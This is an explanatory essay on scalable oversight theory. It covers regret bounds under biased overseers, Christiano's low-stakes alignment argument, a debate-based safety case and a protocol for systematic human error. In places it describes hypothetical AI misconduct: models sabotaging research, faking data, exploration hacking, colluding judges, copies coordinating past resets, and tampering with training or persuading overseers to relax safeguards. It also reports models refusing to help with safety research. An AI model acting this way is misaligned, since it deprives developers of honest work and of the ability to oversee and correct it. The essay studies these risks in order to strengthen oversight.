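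These formulas are for an idealised version of the networks, though simulations matched them closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which combines theory with language-model experiments, gives similar advice for different models, recommending against training the strong model for too long on weak labels. OpenAI also saw promise in early stopping in its 2023 experiments.

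It is hard to know when to stop training. In Oliveira and Paquette's networks, the best stopping time depends on how complex the true pattern is, and a target that mixes simple and complex patterns may need a different stopping time for each. Judged loss doesn't show when the student begins to copy the supervisor's mistakes, because it keeps falling as this happens. Adding a second source of labels doesn't generally solve the problem if that source is also biased, as *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows for a regression setting.

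A small number of correct labels can help a great deal here. Li and Cai consider how many a developer would need to decide which of several supervisors a student should learn from and how much weight to give each. The labels are needed only to settle comparisons between the resulting students that unlabelled data cannot settle. With five supervisors, there are at most four such comparisons, however many features the student uses.

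## The low-stakes alignment argument and its unbiased objective

A sycophantic chatbot mostly does harm gradually, through many slightly worse answers, and its developer can retrain it along the way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built a research problem around such situations in *low stakes alignment* (2021). He argues that if a small number of decisions can never matter much, developers can keep retraining a model on whatever it encounters, and their main remaining difficulty is finding a good objective. The argument uses a regret bound, and its formal version assumes that the training signal is right on average.

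### Decisions that matter only on average

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This excludes situations where an AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from humans. He divides alignment into solving low-stakes problems and handling catastrophes, and starts with low stakes because he can define the term precisely.

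In the formal definition, an AI receives T inputs and produces T outputs. U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and behaves in an aligned way at every later step. For any two outputs y and y′, U[t](y) and U[t](y′) differ by at most ρ, so one decision can lower expected utility by at most ρ. Developers can retrain the AI with latency k, meaning they can train on all data up to step t before the AI makes decision t + k.

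The goal is for total utility over T decisions to be within O(ρk√T), or some constant times ρk√T, of what an aligned model would achieve. Suppose ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant is 1. The bound then allows a shortfall of 100,000 after 1 million decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and a shortfall of 1 million after 100 million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would equal the total value at stake, and a model could cause that disaster and still meet the bound.

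### Why retraining leaves the objective as the main problem

Alignment researchers often distinguish outer alignment, which means finding a good objective, from inner alignment, which means making sure a model robustly pursues that objective. Much of the worry about inner alignment concerns distributional shift, where a model that behaves well on its training inputs can behave badly on new ones.

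Regret bounds like Hedge's hold for any sequence of inputs, including one that changes halfway through. A model that answers tax questions will make mistakes when the law changes, but each mistake causes a loss of at most ρ, and retraining on correctly graded answers to the new questions makes mistakes less frequent. If some available policy handles both the old law and the new one, the bound limits how much the model's total loss can exceed that policy's. The guarantee covers only a model that stays in training. If developers freeze the model, its later behaviour can be arbitrarily bad, as Christiano accepted in a separate discussion of regret bounds.

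One reader compared the low-stakes assumption with a more obvious way to isolate the objective, which is to assume that the AI system is trying to optimise the true reward. The reader preferred Christiano's assumption because it concerns the environment rather than the AI system, so researchers can't exploit it as easily with an unrealistic design. Christiano agreed and said the assumption does not excuse a training method that itself raises the stakes. He also admitted that U depends partly on the training procedure, so some cheating is still possible.

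### From total utility to single decisions

To apply a regret bound, Christiano has to express the shortfall in total utility as a sum of losses from individual decisions. Let y[t] be the model's output at step t and y*[t] be the aligned model's output. Then U[0](y*[0]) is the utility of aligned decisions throughout, and U[T](y[T]) is the utility actually obtained.

Because U assumes aligned behaviour after the decision in question,

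U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]).

Both sides describe the same course of events, in which the model gives its actual output at step t and aligned outputs from then on. If we write out the sum of U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) over all steps, neighbouring terms cancel, and

U[0](y*[0]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])).

Suppose the outcome would be worth 100 if every decision were aligned. The model's first decision reduces this value to 98, its second leaves it at 98, and its third reduces it to 93. The total shortfall is 7, the sum of the losses from the three decisions (2, 0 and 5).

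Each term in the sum concerns one decision and is at most ρ, so we can treat it as the regret of one round. Christiano proposes training the model with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that seems to reduce the loss. If k is 1, the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), and the aligned model stays fixed, SGD's regret is of order ρ√T.

Christiano works through only this case and says that longer latencies are basically the same. One way to see this is to run k copies of the learner in rotation, so that each makes every kth decision and sees the result of its last decision before making the next. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has regret of order ρ√(T/k), so together they have regret of order ρ√(kT), which is within the target.

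Here, SGD needs a loss function that is an unbiased estimator of the expected U[t](y) for an output y sampled from the model. Exact utilities are unnecessary because individual estimates can be very noisy, as long as they are right on average.

### Replacing the unbiased estimator

Raters who reward agreement don't provide such an estimator. To follow the consequence for SGD, let w stand for the model's parameters, w* for the best ones and F for the true loss. The gradient ∇F gives the direction and steepness of the loss. For a convex loss,

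F(w) − F(w*) ≤ ∇F(w) · (w − w*).

A learner that receives unbiased gradients can keep the total of the right-hand side small. If the average gradient it receives is ∇F(w) + b, it instead keeps the total of (∇F(w) + b) · (w − w*) small, which leaves a remainder of −b · (w − w*) in each round. When the bias b has length at most δ and no two parameter settings are more than D apart, this remainder is at most δD per round and δDT over T rounds.

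Cutkosky and Busa-Fekete (2018), in *Distributed Stochastic Optimization via Adaptive SGD*, prove this for a fixed convex loss, and the same step works if the loss changes from round to round. They also quote a bound for AdaGrad, a variant of SGD. If no gradient has length above G, its regret on the gradients it receives is at most DG√(2T). So

true regret ≤ DG√(2T) + δDT,

with both sides in expectation. (A safety case built on debate later added a similar term, ρε′T, to Christiano's bound, where ε′ is the fraction of judgments that are wrong.)

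The earlier example of the flattering answer fits this formula. Let w be the probability that the model flatters, so D = 1. The true loss has a slope of 0.10 in w, but the lenient overseer's grades give a slope of −0.05. The gradient bias therefore has size δ = 0.15, and over 10,000 rounds δDT is 1,500, the bias term found earlier.

In this example, SGD moves w towards 1 at any step size, and smaller steps only slow it down. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (2023) describes the general result that when SGD has no control over the bias, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the bias, and smaller steps do not remove the error the bias causes.

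The damage can be much smaller than δDT if the true loss is curved. Suppose the loss is (w − w*)²/2 and the overseer overstates its slope by δ everywhere. The learner settles at w* − δ, where its excess true loss is δ²/2. With δ = 0.1 and D = 1, that is 0.005 per round, compared with an upper bound of 0.1. The total still grows in proportion to T. In the choice between accuracy and flattery, the loss is not curved, so the learner goes all the way to the worse answer.

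### Bias that effort can reduce

The bias in Cutkosky and Busa-Fekete's analysis comes from estimating a gradient on a finite batch of examples and reusing the estimate for many steps, not from human judgment. With batches of more than T² examples, they reduce the bias to about 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, so its total contribution hardly grows with T. Larger batches reduce this bias because it is sampling noise that persists between steps, but they would not correct an overseer's preference for flattery.

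Other biases can be reduced only by accepting more noise. Grading financial advice by how satisfied clients are that afternoon gives consistent but biased grades. Grading it by their wealth ten years later removes much of the bias, but the grades then depend heavily on luck. Hu and colleagues analyse this trade-off using an oracle, a source of gradient estimates, whose tolerance the algorithm can set. Lowering the tolerance reduces the bias of the estimates but increases their variance.

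If the bias is proportional to the tolerance and the variance to its inverse square, the best achievable error is of order T^(−1/4). If the bias is instead proportional to the square of the tolerance, the rate improves to T^(−1/3). For smooth convex losses, the upper and lower bounds match up to constants, so no algorithm that relies only on these properties of the oracle can improve the rate. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the slower rate and 1,000 times as many at the faster one, compared with 100 times as many for unbiased gradients. If no setting reduces the bias, the worst-case error stops shrinking.

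Christiano's argument therefore still holds, with slower convergence, if the overseer starts out biased but developers can keep reducing the bias as training continues.

### What the argument needs from the overseer

If the bias does not shrink, the loss it can cause has to be small compared with the total value at stake. With a bias of up to 0.01 on each of a million decisions, the ceiling on that loss, 2εT, is 20,000. This might be acceptable if the deployment is worth a million in total, but not if it is worth 30,000. Making more decisions does not help, because the value and the possible loss both grow with the number of decisions.

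Lowering the stakes by splitting decisions into smaller ones doesn't reduce the bias term in the regret bound. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions, each with stake ρ = 1 and bias ε = 0.05. The statistical term ρ√T is 100 and the bias term 2εT is 1,000. The company then splits every decision into 100 smaller ones, each with a hundredth of the stake and a hundredth of the bias, and retrains after each. The statistical term falls to 10, but the bias term is still 1,000.

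The argument also requires that the AI cannot quickly tamper with its objective. The low-stakes assumption rules out sudden tampering, such as a system seizing control of its own training, but not slow influence. One reader gave the example of an AI that subtly changes its designers' preferences during training. The AI's own outputs would then increase the overseer's bias, and retraining would follow the changed preferences.

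Finally, the overseer's judgments have to remain good as the inputs change. A reader pointed out that the training signal must do all the generalising the model no longer has to do. When the tax law changes, the model can learn the new law from graded answers, but the overseer must already understand it to grade them. Suppose an overseer's bias is at most 0.01 on 8,000 familiar questions and at most 0.10 on 2,000 new ones. The bias can then add up to 2 × (80 + 200) = 560 to the regret, with 400 of that coming from the new questions. Retraining makes the model adapt faster to the overseer's grades on those questions, including the incorrect grades.

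The reader's objection seems right, and Christiano does not treat generalisation as solved. He says that if he had assumed correct generalisation, he might have overlooked how models generalise from questions we can evaluate to questions we can't. He considers this issue part of the core of outer alignment.

The model's behaviour also affects which outputs the overseer has to judge. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with methods that make training robust to errors in a fixed set of comparisons. In online training, errors in the feedback can change the model and therefore which outputs are compared next. A bound on the overseer's bias therefore has to cover the outputs the model will produce after training on the overseer's earlier errors.

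### A thousand small steps

A situation can be unsafe as a whole even when each decision in it is low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change happens in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still get much worse if humans did not understand the individual pieces.

How much value can be lost depends heavily on whether the overseer is biased. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions, each of which can destroy 0.1% of what we value (T = 1,000 and ρ = 0.001). With an unbiased overseer and a constant of 1, the regret bound ρ√T allows a loss of about 3%. If the overseer prefers the harmful option every time because it can't see the harm, the loss can reach 100%. No single decision would look alarming, and the model's regret as judged by the overseer could be zero.

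A more optimistic reader later wrote that existing techniques were good enough to consider low-stakes alignment solved. The GPT-4o update offers some support for this view, since OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. But the user ratings from OpenAI's trial had looked good, so more of the same ratings would probably not have prompted the withdrawal. The harm was also one that people could recognise once they looked for it.

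### Utilities that nobody can compute

Christiano concedes that developers cannot compute the true utility differences, because which decision is best may depend on hard empirical questions that nobody can settle for years. He therefore offers a weaker guarantee that the model does as well as the aligned one in subjective expectation, that is, according to our own beliefs. He thinks this does not change the basic picture.

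His earlier post *Towards formalizing universality* contains a definition that makes the fallback more precise. It compares two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of a third, which we can take to be ours. Let E be our expectation and E₁(X) the first party's estimate of some quantity X. The first party's beliefs "dominate" the second's if

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁(X) | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. If we learn that the first party puts a loss at 0.25 and the second puts it at 0.40, we expect it to be about 0.25.

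Now let the overseer be the first party and the model the second, and let X be an output's true loss. The overseer's estimate is the judged loss, so the condition becomes

E[judged loss − true loss | Φ] = 0.

This condition is the unbiasedness assumption applied to our beliefs instead of the facts. It fails if we know that the raters favour agreement, because we would then expect the true loss of an answer that agrees with them to be higher than their grade. If we don't suspect this, the condition can hold while the model learns to flatter them.

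The equation needs to hold for every Φ because training selects outputs that look good. Suppose two answers both have a true loss of 0.30, and as far as we know, the overseer's bias on each is independently +0.15 or −0.15 with equal probability. Our expected bias is zero for either answer. The learner picks the answer with the lower judged loss, which is 0.15 with probability 3/4 and 0.45 otherwise, for an average of 0.225. We should therefore expect a bias of −0.075 on the chosen answer. This overseer doesn't meet the definition, which requires that we still trust the overseer's grade after learning that it was the lower of the two.

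Christiano defends a subjective guarantee by arguing that people work on AI safety because they expect something bad to happen. A technique that removes the reason for that expectation has therefore addressed the original concern, he argues, although bad things may still happen. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to worry, but it doesn't bound the actual loss. It also depends on whose beliefs we use. Christiano notes that engineers at Google might conclude that their AI serves a user's interests reasonably well, while the user disagrees because they hold different beliefs.

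### Neural networks and convexity

The √T bound for SGD requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano acknowledges this and replies that SGD's failure to find the best parameters should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike. He wants low regret against the best *learnable* model. He adds that any satisfactory alignment scheme must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one.

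One reader doubted that the best model SGD can learn from the available data is the right comparator. If the alternative to deploying the AI is to rely on people or on some other automated system, that alternative might do better than any such model. The AI could then have low regret and still do worse than the alternative.

Christiano's formal argument also compares the model with an aligned model that may improve during training, whereas regret bounds usually have a fixed comparator. He is not worried about this difference because similar methods give bounds against the best transformed version of the actual model. He would also accept a bound against the single most competent aligned model at the end of training.

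Recent theory gives his heuristic partial support. Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence*, study losses that are not convex in a model's parameters but become convex under a smooth change of variables unknown to the learner. Such losses occur in some neural network and reinforcement learning problems. Under conditions on the geometry of that change, online gradient descent still has regret of order √T. For a case where one of these conditions fails, they construct a sequence of losses on which its regret grows in proportion to T. For nonconvex losses in general, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

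In 2021, Christiano wrote that every experiment he knew of was broadly consistent with an online bound for neural networks, and that he would revise his view if the evidence changed. Some of the evidence has since changed. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of image classification and reinforcement learning tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network. A model in that condition cannot keep adapting to new inputs, even if its objective is good.

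*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the same problem in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The models trained on one language after another, and a Vietnamese test measured how well they could still learn. This ability declined later in larger models, but the delay grew less than proportionally with model size.

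These experiments may not apply to deployed systems. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, object that the usual benchmarks switch abruptly between tasks, whereas something like human language changes gradually. But the multilingual experiments also found a loss of plasticity when the mix of languages stayed constant, so abrupt changes can't be the whole explanation. Another reason for doubt is that the models were tiny by current standards. If deployed systems do lose plasticity, developers could occasionally retrain from a fresh network, which would make retraining more expensive and probably increase the latency k. Loss of plasticity therefore weakens the assumption that retraining keeps working, but probably does not make it unusable.

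### Whether training can use up the regret

In the separate discussion of regret bounds, a reader asked Christiano whether developers could use up a model's allowed regret before deployment. If the bound allows a total regret of 1,000 and the model's mistakes have already added up to 1,000, it should incur little further regret, whatever inputs come next.

Christiano replied that this was extremely infeasible because developers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make. The reader then pointed out that if developers stopped early, with the model's regret 1,000 below the bound, the model could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the guarantee. Christiano agreed, but said he wanted only a lower bound on average performance over the questions the model actually receives. Someone who needed one good answer might have to ask 1,001 times, which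 would still be a tiny fraction of the training.

The reader still worried that the missing regret could occur at any point after deployment, and that correcting it might take human feedback that arrives very slowly compared with the speed of AI systems. Developers would then have to fall behind their competitors or continue without enough oversight. Christiano accepted that the regret could occur later, as it can for any machine learning system, but noted that an unaligned system can get new training data from the world without waiting for humans. He thought that, if his approach worked at all, it could more likely than not reduce the human's part to small queries or eliminate it.

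Christiano's reply seems adequate for his purpose, because low stakes make a run of 1,000 bad answers survivable. But it assumes an unbiased overseer. When the overseer is biased, the limit on true regret rises by up to 2ε with each further decision, so there is no fixed allowance for training to use up. With ρ = 1, a constant of 1 and ε = 0.01, the statistical part of the limit is 1,000 after a million decisions, and the part due to bias is 20,000. A second million decisions adds about 414 to the statistical part and another 20,000 to the part due to bias.

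## A debate safety case with a bounded error rate

Christiano's low-stakes argument needs a training signal that is right on average. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, allow the signal to be systematically wrong, provided the trained system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases. This fraction adds a separate term to their regret bound, and they argue that a developer can tolerate the added regret.

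A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries use them. Buhl and her three co-authors, all at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sketched a safety case that a developer might make one day, leaving blanks where the research does not exist yet. They did not think anyone could make the argument convincingly with the techniques of 2025.

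The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send a question to an offline datacentre. The agent works on it for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues focus mainly on the danger of research sabotage, such as the agent faking data so that developers trust a false result.

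### Training by debate

Debate is a way to judge answers that are too difficult for a person to evaluate unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. In recursive debate, the systems split the disputed claim into subclaims, choose one to argue about, and split that again until a person can settle the remaining question. A dispute about whether an experiment supports its conclusion might be narrowed to whether one row of a table leaves out the failed runs.

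Buhl and colleagues hypothesise that a judge who could examine every branch of the argument would usually reach the truth, but examining them all would take far too much work. They hope that skilled debaters will head for the branch that matters, so that following a single path gives the same result.

One known problem is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues planned to use a new protocol in which a "prover" offers subclaims and an "estimator" assigns them probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later proved that answering correctly is an equilibrium of this game under certain conditions. One is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer.

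The safety case has four key claims:

1. Training has brought the agent to an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by switching to another policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Online training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit slightly above ε′.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

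To show that training has reached equilibrium, developers must rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to do this and call it a major gap. A critic commenting on UK AISI's forum version of the sketch argued that a complete solution would have to make an AI reveal anything it knows that humans could verify, which seems almost as hard as alignment.

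Even a complete solution to the exploration problem would not correct the judge's errors. Buhl and colleagues point out that more exploration doesn't necessarily help if the reward is bad. An agent that tries everything will also find the false arguments that the judge rewards.

### The regret bound

Most of the sketch treats outcomes as simply acceptable or unacceptable. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues write that a continuous version of their claim could be a regret bound of

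O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

As in Christiano's argument, ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, k is the retraining latency, measured in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. The first term is Christiano's bound for a perfect training signal. The second bounds the loss from mistakes, since an agent that is wrong in a fraction ε′ of its decisions makes ε′T mistakes, and each causes a loss of at most ρ.

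They don't derive this bound, but the general bias term 2εT leads to the same form. If the judge is off by up to ρ on each output in a fraction ε′ of decisions and right in all the others, that term becomes 2ρε′T, and the O notation omits the factor of 2.

Suppose ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, and ignore all constants. The two terms are equal when k√T = ε′T, which gives

T = (k/ε′)² = 1,000,000.

| Decisions (T) | ρk√T | ρε′T | Sum per decision |
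|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.011 |

At 100 million decisions, the second term is ten times the first, and the sum per decision is approaching the bias floor of 0.01. The real constants could change the crossover point substantially. If the first term had a constant of 5, the two terms would be equal at 25 million decisions.

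Faster retraining doesn't reduce the second term. Cutting k from 10 to 1 reduces the first term tenfold, so the two terms are already equal at 10,000 decisions. The sum after a million decisions falls only from 20,000 to 11,000.

The fraction ε′ differs from ε, the largest bias on any single output. If a judge slightly overrates one side in every debate but always picks the right winner, ε is positive and the bias adds nothing to ε′. If a judge is perfect in 99 debates out of 100 and completely fooled in the other, ε′ is only 0.01, but ε can be as large as the scale allows.

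### What the error rate includes

Three kinds of error contribute to ε′. Human judges are systematically wrong about some questions. The model that simulates them during training may predict their judgments incorrectly. And training only approximates an equilibrium, so the debaters' probabilities are slightly off, which can change the answer to an unstable question. If these sources made the agent wrong on 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2% of questions respectively, ε′ would be at most 1%, and less if the errors overlapped.

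Buhl and colleagues expect prover-estimator debate to produce no answer to unstable questions. Instability would then make the agent less useful but not less truthful.

The debate format can add errors. A debater might use the same word in different senses in two subclaims, so that a false conclusion seems to follow. A judge who sees only one of the subclaims would not notice.

The human contribution to ε′ can also be much larger than the rate at which people misjudge ordinary questions. Suppose an argument depends on 100 small questions, and judges are independently wrong about each with a probability of 1%. The chance that they are wrong about at least one is 63%, and a skilled debater will try to steer the debate there. (Protocols that let a debater overrule human answers are one response.)

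### Evidence about human judges

Noise averages out, so Buhl and colleagues need to bound only systematic error. They split this requirement into two claims, one that human judgments have bounded systematic error relative to reality and one that simulated judgments have bounded systematic error relative to human judgments. Because the errors could add up, ε′ is small only if both bounds are small.

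They propose testing the claim about humans with trial debates. In areas such as mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. Elsewhere, they can at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether judges fall for known biases.

In one such trial, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Sometimes that side was accusing the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

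That is a large shift for a safety case with a target error rate of around 1%. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average trick probably works less well. But debaters trained to win would similarly select tricks that change verdicts. An honest debater could also use the same tricks, which might cancel some of the effect.

More encouragingly, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debates concerned unfamiliar science and technology, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead. The best method of combining several people's votes reached 65.3% accuracy.

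These results support debate as a method but don't come close to establishing a small ε′, since individual judges were still wrong about 42% of the time. The judges were not experts, and the debates had only three short turns per side, without the recursive splitting that the sketch relies on. Better debates might have a much lower error rate, but the safety case would need evidence of that.

Buhl and colleagues list three "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. One is that good judgment in domains where answers can be checked might not carry over to other domains. Trial debates need questions with known answers, and the two experiments used solved mysteries and established facts. An AI research agent would have to answer questions such as whether a test result from a small model applies to a much larger one.

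They had limited the agent to AI research partly because they expected less human bias there. Three of the four authors were later more pessimistic about alignment research in particular. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In physics, experiments eventually correct such mistakes. But if a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous AI, the correction may come too late.

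Another defeater is that judges may have biases nobody has thought to test. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives a reason to expect such biases, since the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it. A debater could mislead a judge without saying anything false, so a trial that measured only whether judges notice false statements would miss the problem. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* still lists systematic human error as a problem for researchers to map and reduce.

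The remaining defeater is that nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. That level depends on how much damage the errors can do, which is the subject of the fourth key claim.

### Evidence about simulated judges

For the claim about simulated judges, Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They suggest testing whether the model is capable of the deception and planning this would require, because a model without those capabilities cannot scheme.

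These tests address sabotage but not ordinary inaccuracy. An honest model can respond to a debate differently from a person. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Those models gave their own verdicts, so a model trained to imitate human judges might match human verdicts more closely.

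Combining several simulated judges may not help much. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that when AI judges disagree with human votes, they tend to do so on the same comparisons, and that a majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge. It also cites research in which, even when all twelve AI judges chose the same response, a human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Part of that disagreement must come from inconsistent human voters, but the overlap between the judges' errors suggests that they share biases.

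### Counting bad actions

Even a small ε′ leaves a regret term that grows linearly with the number of decisions. At an error rate of 1%, a million decisions include about 10,000 mistakes. Buhl and colleagues accept this and argue that the mistakes cannot add up to a disaster.

They can't tell where the judge fails, so they assume every mistake has the worst possible effect, as if a competent adversary had chosen it. They then argue that successful sabotage requires at least Z bad actions in one run, and that the agent will not take that many before the reset.

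They give no values, so suppose that a 12-hour run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and Z is 50. The agent makes 10 mistakes per run on average. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of 50 or more is below one in a quadrillion, and the argument holds.

Now suppose the developers let the agent work for five days, so that a run contains 10,000 actions. The error rate is still 1%, but the agent makes about 100 mistakes per run. That is twice as many as sabotage requires, so the argument fails in almost every run.

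The Z-actions argument depends on whether the mistakes in any single run reach a threshold, whereas in the regret bound every mistake adds to the loss. A hundred short runs contain about 1,000 mistakes in total, but the sabotage still fails because no run comes near 50 mistakes.

The safety case then depends on Z, which developers would have to estimate by imagining how sabotage might work. Buhl and colleagues note that online training could also lower Z over time by making the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions. If Z fell to 10 in the example, a 12-hour run would include at least that many bad actions more than half the time.

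The finished paper also has to pass a separate check. A version of the model debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it wins every debate. This is very effective against noise. A false paper that has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate would pass all ten debates once in 10 billion attempts. But if the paper exploits a bias and has a 99% chance of passing each debate, it passes all ten about 90% of the time.

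The worst-case assumption may be too pessimistic. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that judges miss severe errors less often than minor ones. If the average mistake caused a loss of 0.01 instead of 1, the total loss over a million decisions with a 1% error rate would be 100 instead of 10,000. But a sabotaging agent would look specifically for severe errors that judges miss.

### When mistakes cluster

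The calculation with 50 bad actions relied on mistakes being independent, which the regret bound doesn't guarantee. The bound limits the average error rate, but mistakes could still be concentrated in a few runs. In a hundred runs of 1,000 actions, a 1% error rate allows 1,000 mistakes, so 20 runs could have 50 each and the other 80 none. A fifth of the runs would then reach Z, compared with fewer than one in a quadrillion if the mistakes were independent.

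UK AISI pointed out in its 2025 research agenda that learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, but the worst case for safety is an AI that chooses where to fail.

Without independence, the chance that a run reaches Z can be as high as the average number of mistakes per run divided by Z, which is 10/50, or 20%, in the example. This formula can be used to estimate how low the error rate must be. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains an example safety case that limits the probability of harm from a scheming agent to 1 in 40,000. If that limit applied to each run, the example would require an average of no more than 0.00125 mistakes per run, or one in every 800,000 actions, and the assumed rate of 1% is 8,000 times that.

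Safety engineers have another way to decide when a risk is low enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Someone must then explicitly accept the remaining risk, which would at least make them accountable for the decision. But this approach requires an estimate of the remaining risk, which is hard to give when the judges may have unknown biases.

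Feakins and colleagues, whose survey includes this sketch, also criticise AI safety cases for focusing on whether a finished system is safe to deploy instead of how its developers built it. That criticism applies less to this sketch than to most, because the sketch relies mainly on how developers train the agent.

### Whether runs are isolated

Resetting the datacentre is supposed to stop mistakes from accumulating. If an agent could continue its sabotage from one run to the next, the short runs would be no safer than a single long one, because at 10 mistakes per run it would reach Z = 50 after five runs.

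Buhl and colleagues list two ways this could happen. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system. For example, if every copy would choose the same small distortion in the same situation, the copies don't need to pass a message through the reset.

Ordinary use of the system also connects the runs. Developers read one paper before choosing the next question, so a false result can influence later work. Online training also connects them, because its updates to the model are useful only if they survive the reset.

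A model might cause coordinated harm even with an error rate of zero. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk given shortly before the sketch appeared, Pfau (2025) describes a model whose answers are all reasonable but which consistently steers researchers away from one line of work. Pfau hopes to prevent such steering by training models to choose almost randomly among equally good answers, but the method does not exist yet.

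In the forum discussion, one author agreed with a critic that the low-stakes claim is "the weakest part" of the sketch. The author thought the sketch should have covered more fully the chance that the agent might undermine the planned safeguards by persuading people to relax them or by tampering with its own training. The team had spent less time on this claim because they ultimately wanted an argument for high-stakes settings. The author still expected a period in which other security measures could contain these problems while debate caught subtler sabotage.

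*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two of the models often refused to help. This offers some reassurance, but the models date from 2025, and testers can count only the sabotage they recognise.

Mistakes can also coincide without intent to sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of a model share weights and training data, and that human reviewers share biases. Suppose ten papers each have a 5% chance of being wrong about a new model's safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 trillion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, they can all be wrong 5% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods,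 including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine evidence whose errors may be correlated.

In a discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one reader replied that people will know AI-generated research is unreliable and will give it less weight. The main harm would then be lost productivity rather than false confidence. That seems right for errors that people know to expect. But how much weight to give ten agreeing papers depends on how much their errors overlap, and people may not be able to tell that from the papers.

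## A debate protocol that allows for unknown human errors

Systematic human error is a weak point of the debate safety case, because skilled debaters can steer an argument towards the questions that people get wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025), a co-author of the safety case, proposes a rule change that would partly fix this. Irving assumes that people are wrong about a small fraction of questions and that nobody knows which ones. One debater may overrule that fraction of the human answers, so an argument wins only if it doesn't depend on the overruled answers.

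### The assumption about people

Irving represents human judgment as an oracle H, a source of answers that a procedure can consult but not inspect. Given a question, H returns a probability distribution over answers, because people don't all answer alike. If 60% of people get a question wrong, a majority vote of 101 people would be wrong about 98% of the time, so H is effectively wrong on that question.

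The theory of debate also assumes a resource-intensive procedure M that consults H, typically by working through a whole tree of subclaims with human answers at the ends of the branches. A debate follows only part of the tree but is meant to reach the answer M would have given, so even a perfect debate reproduces any mistake in M(H), the result of running M with human answers.

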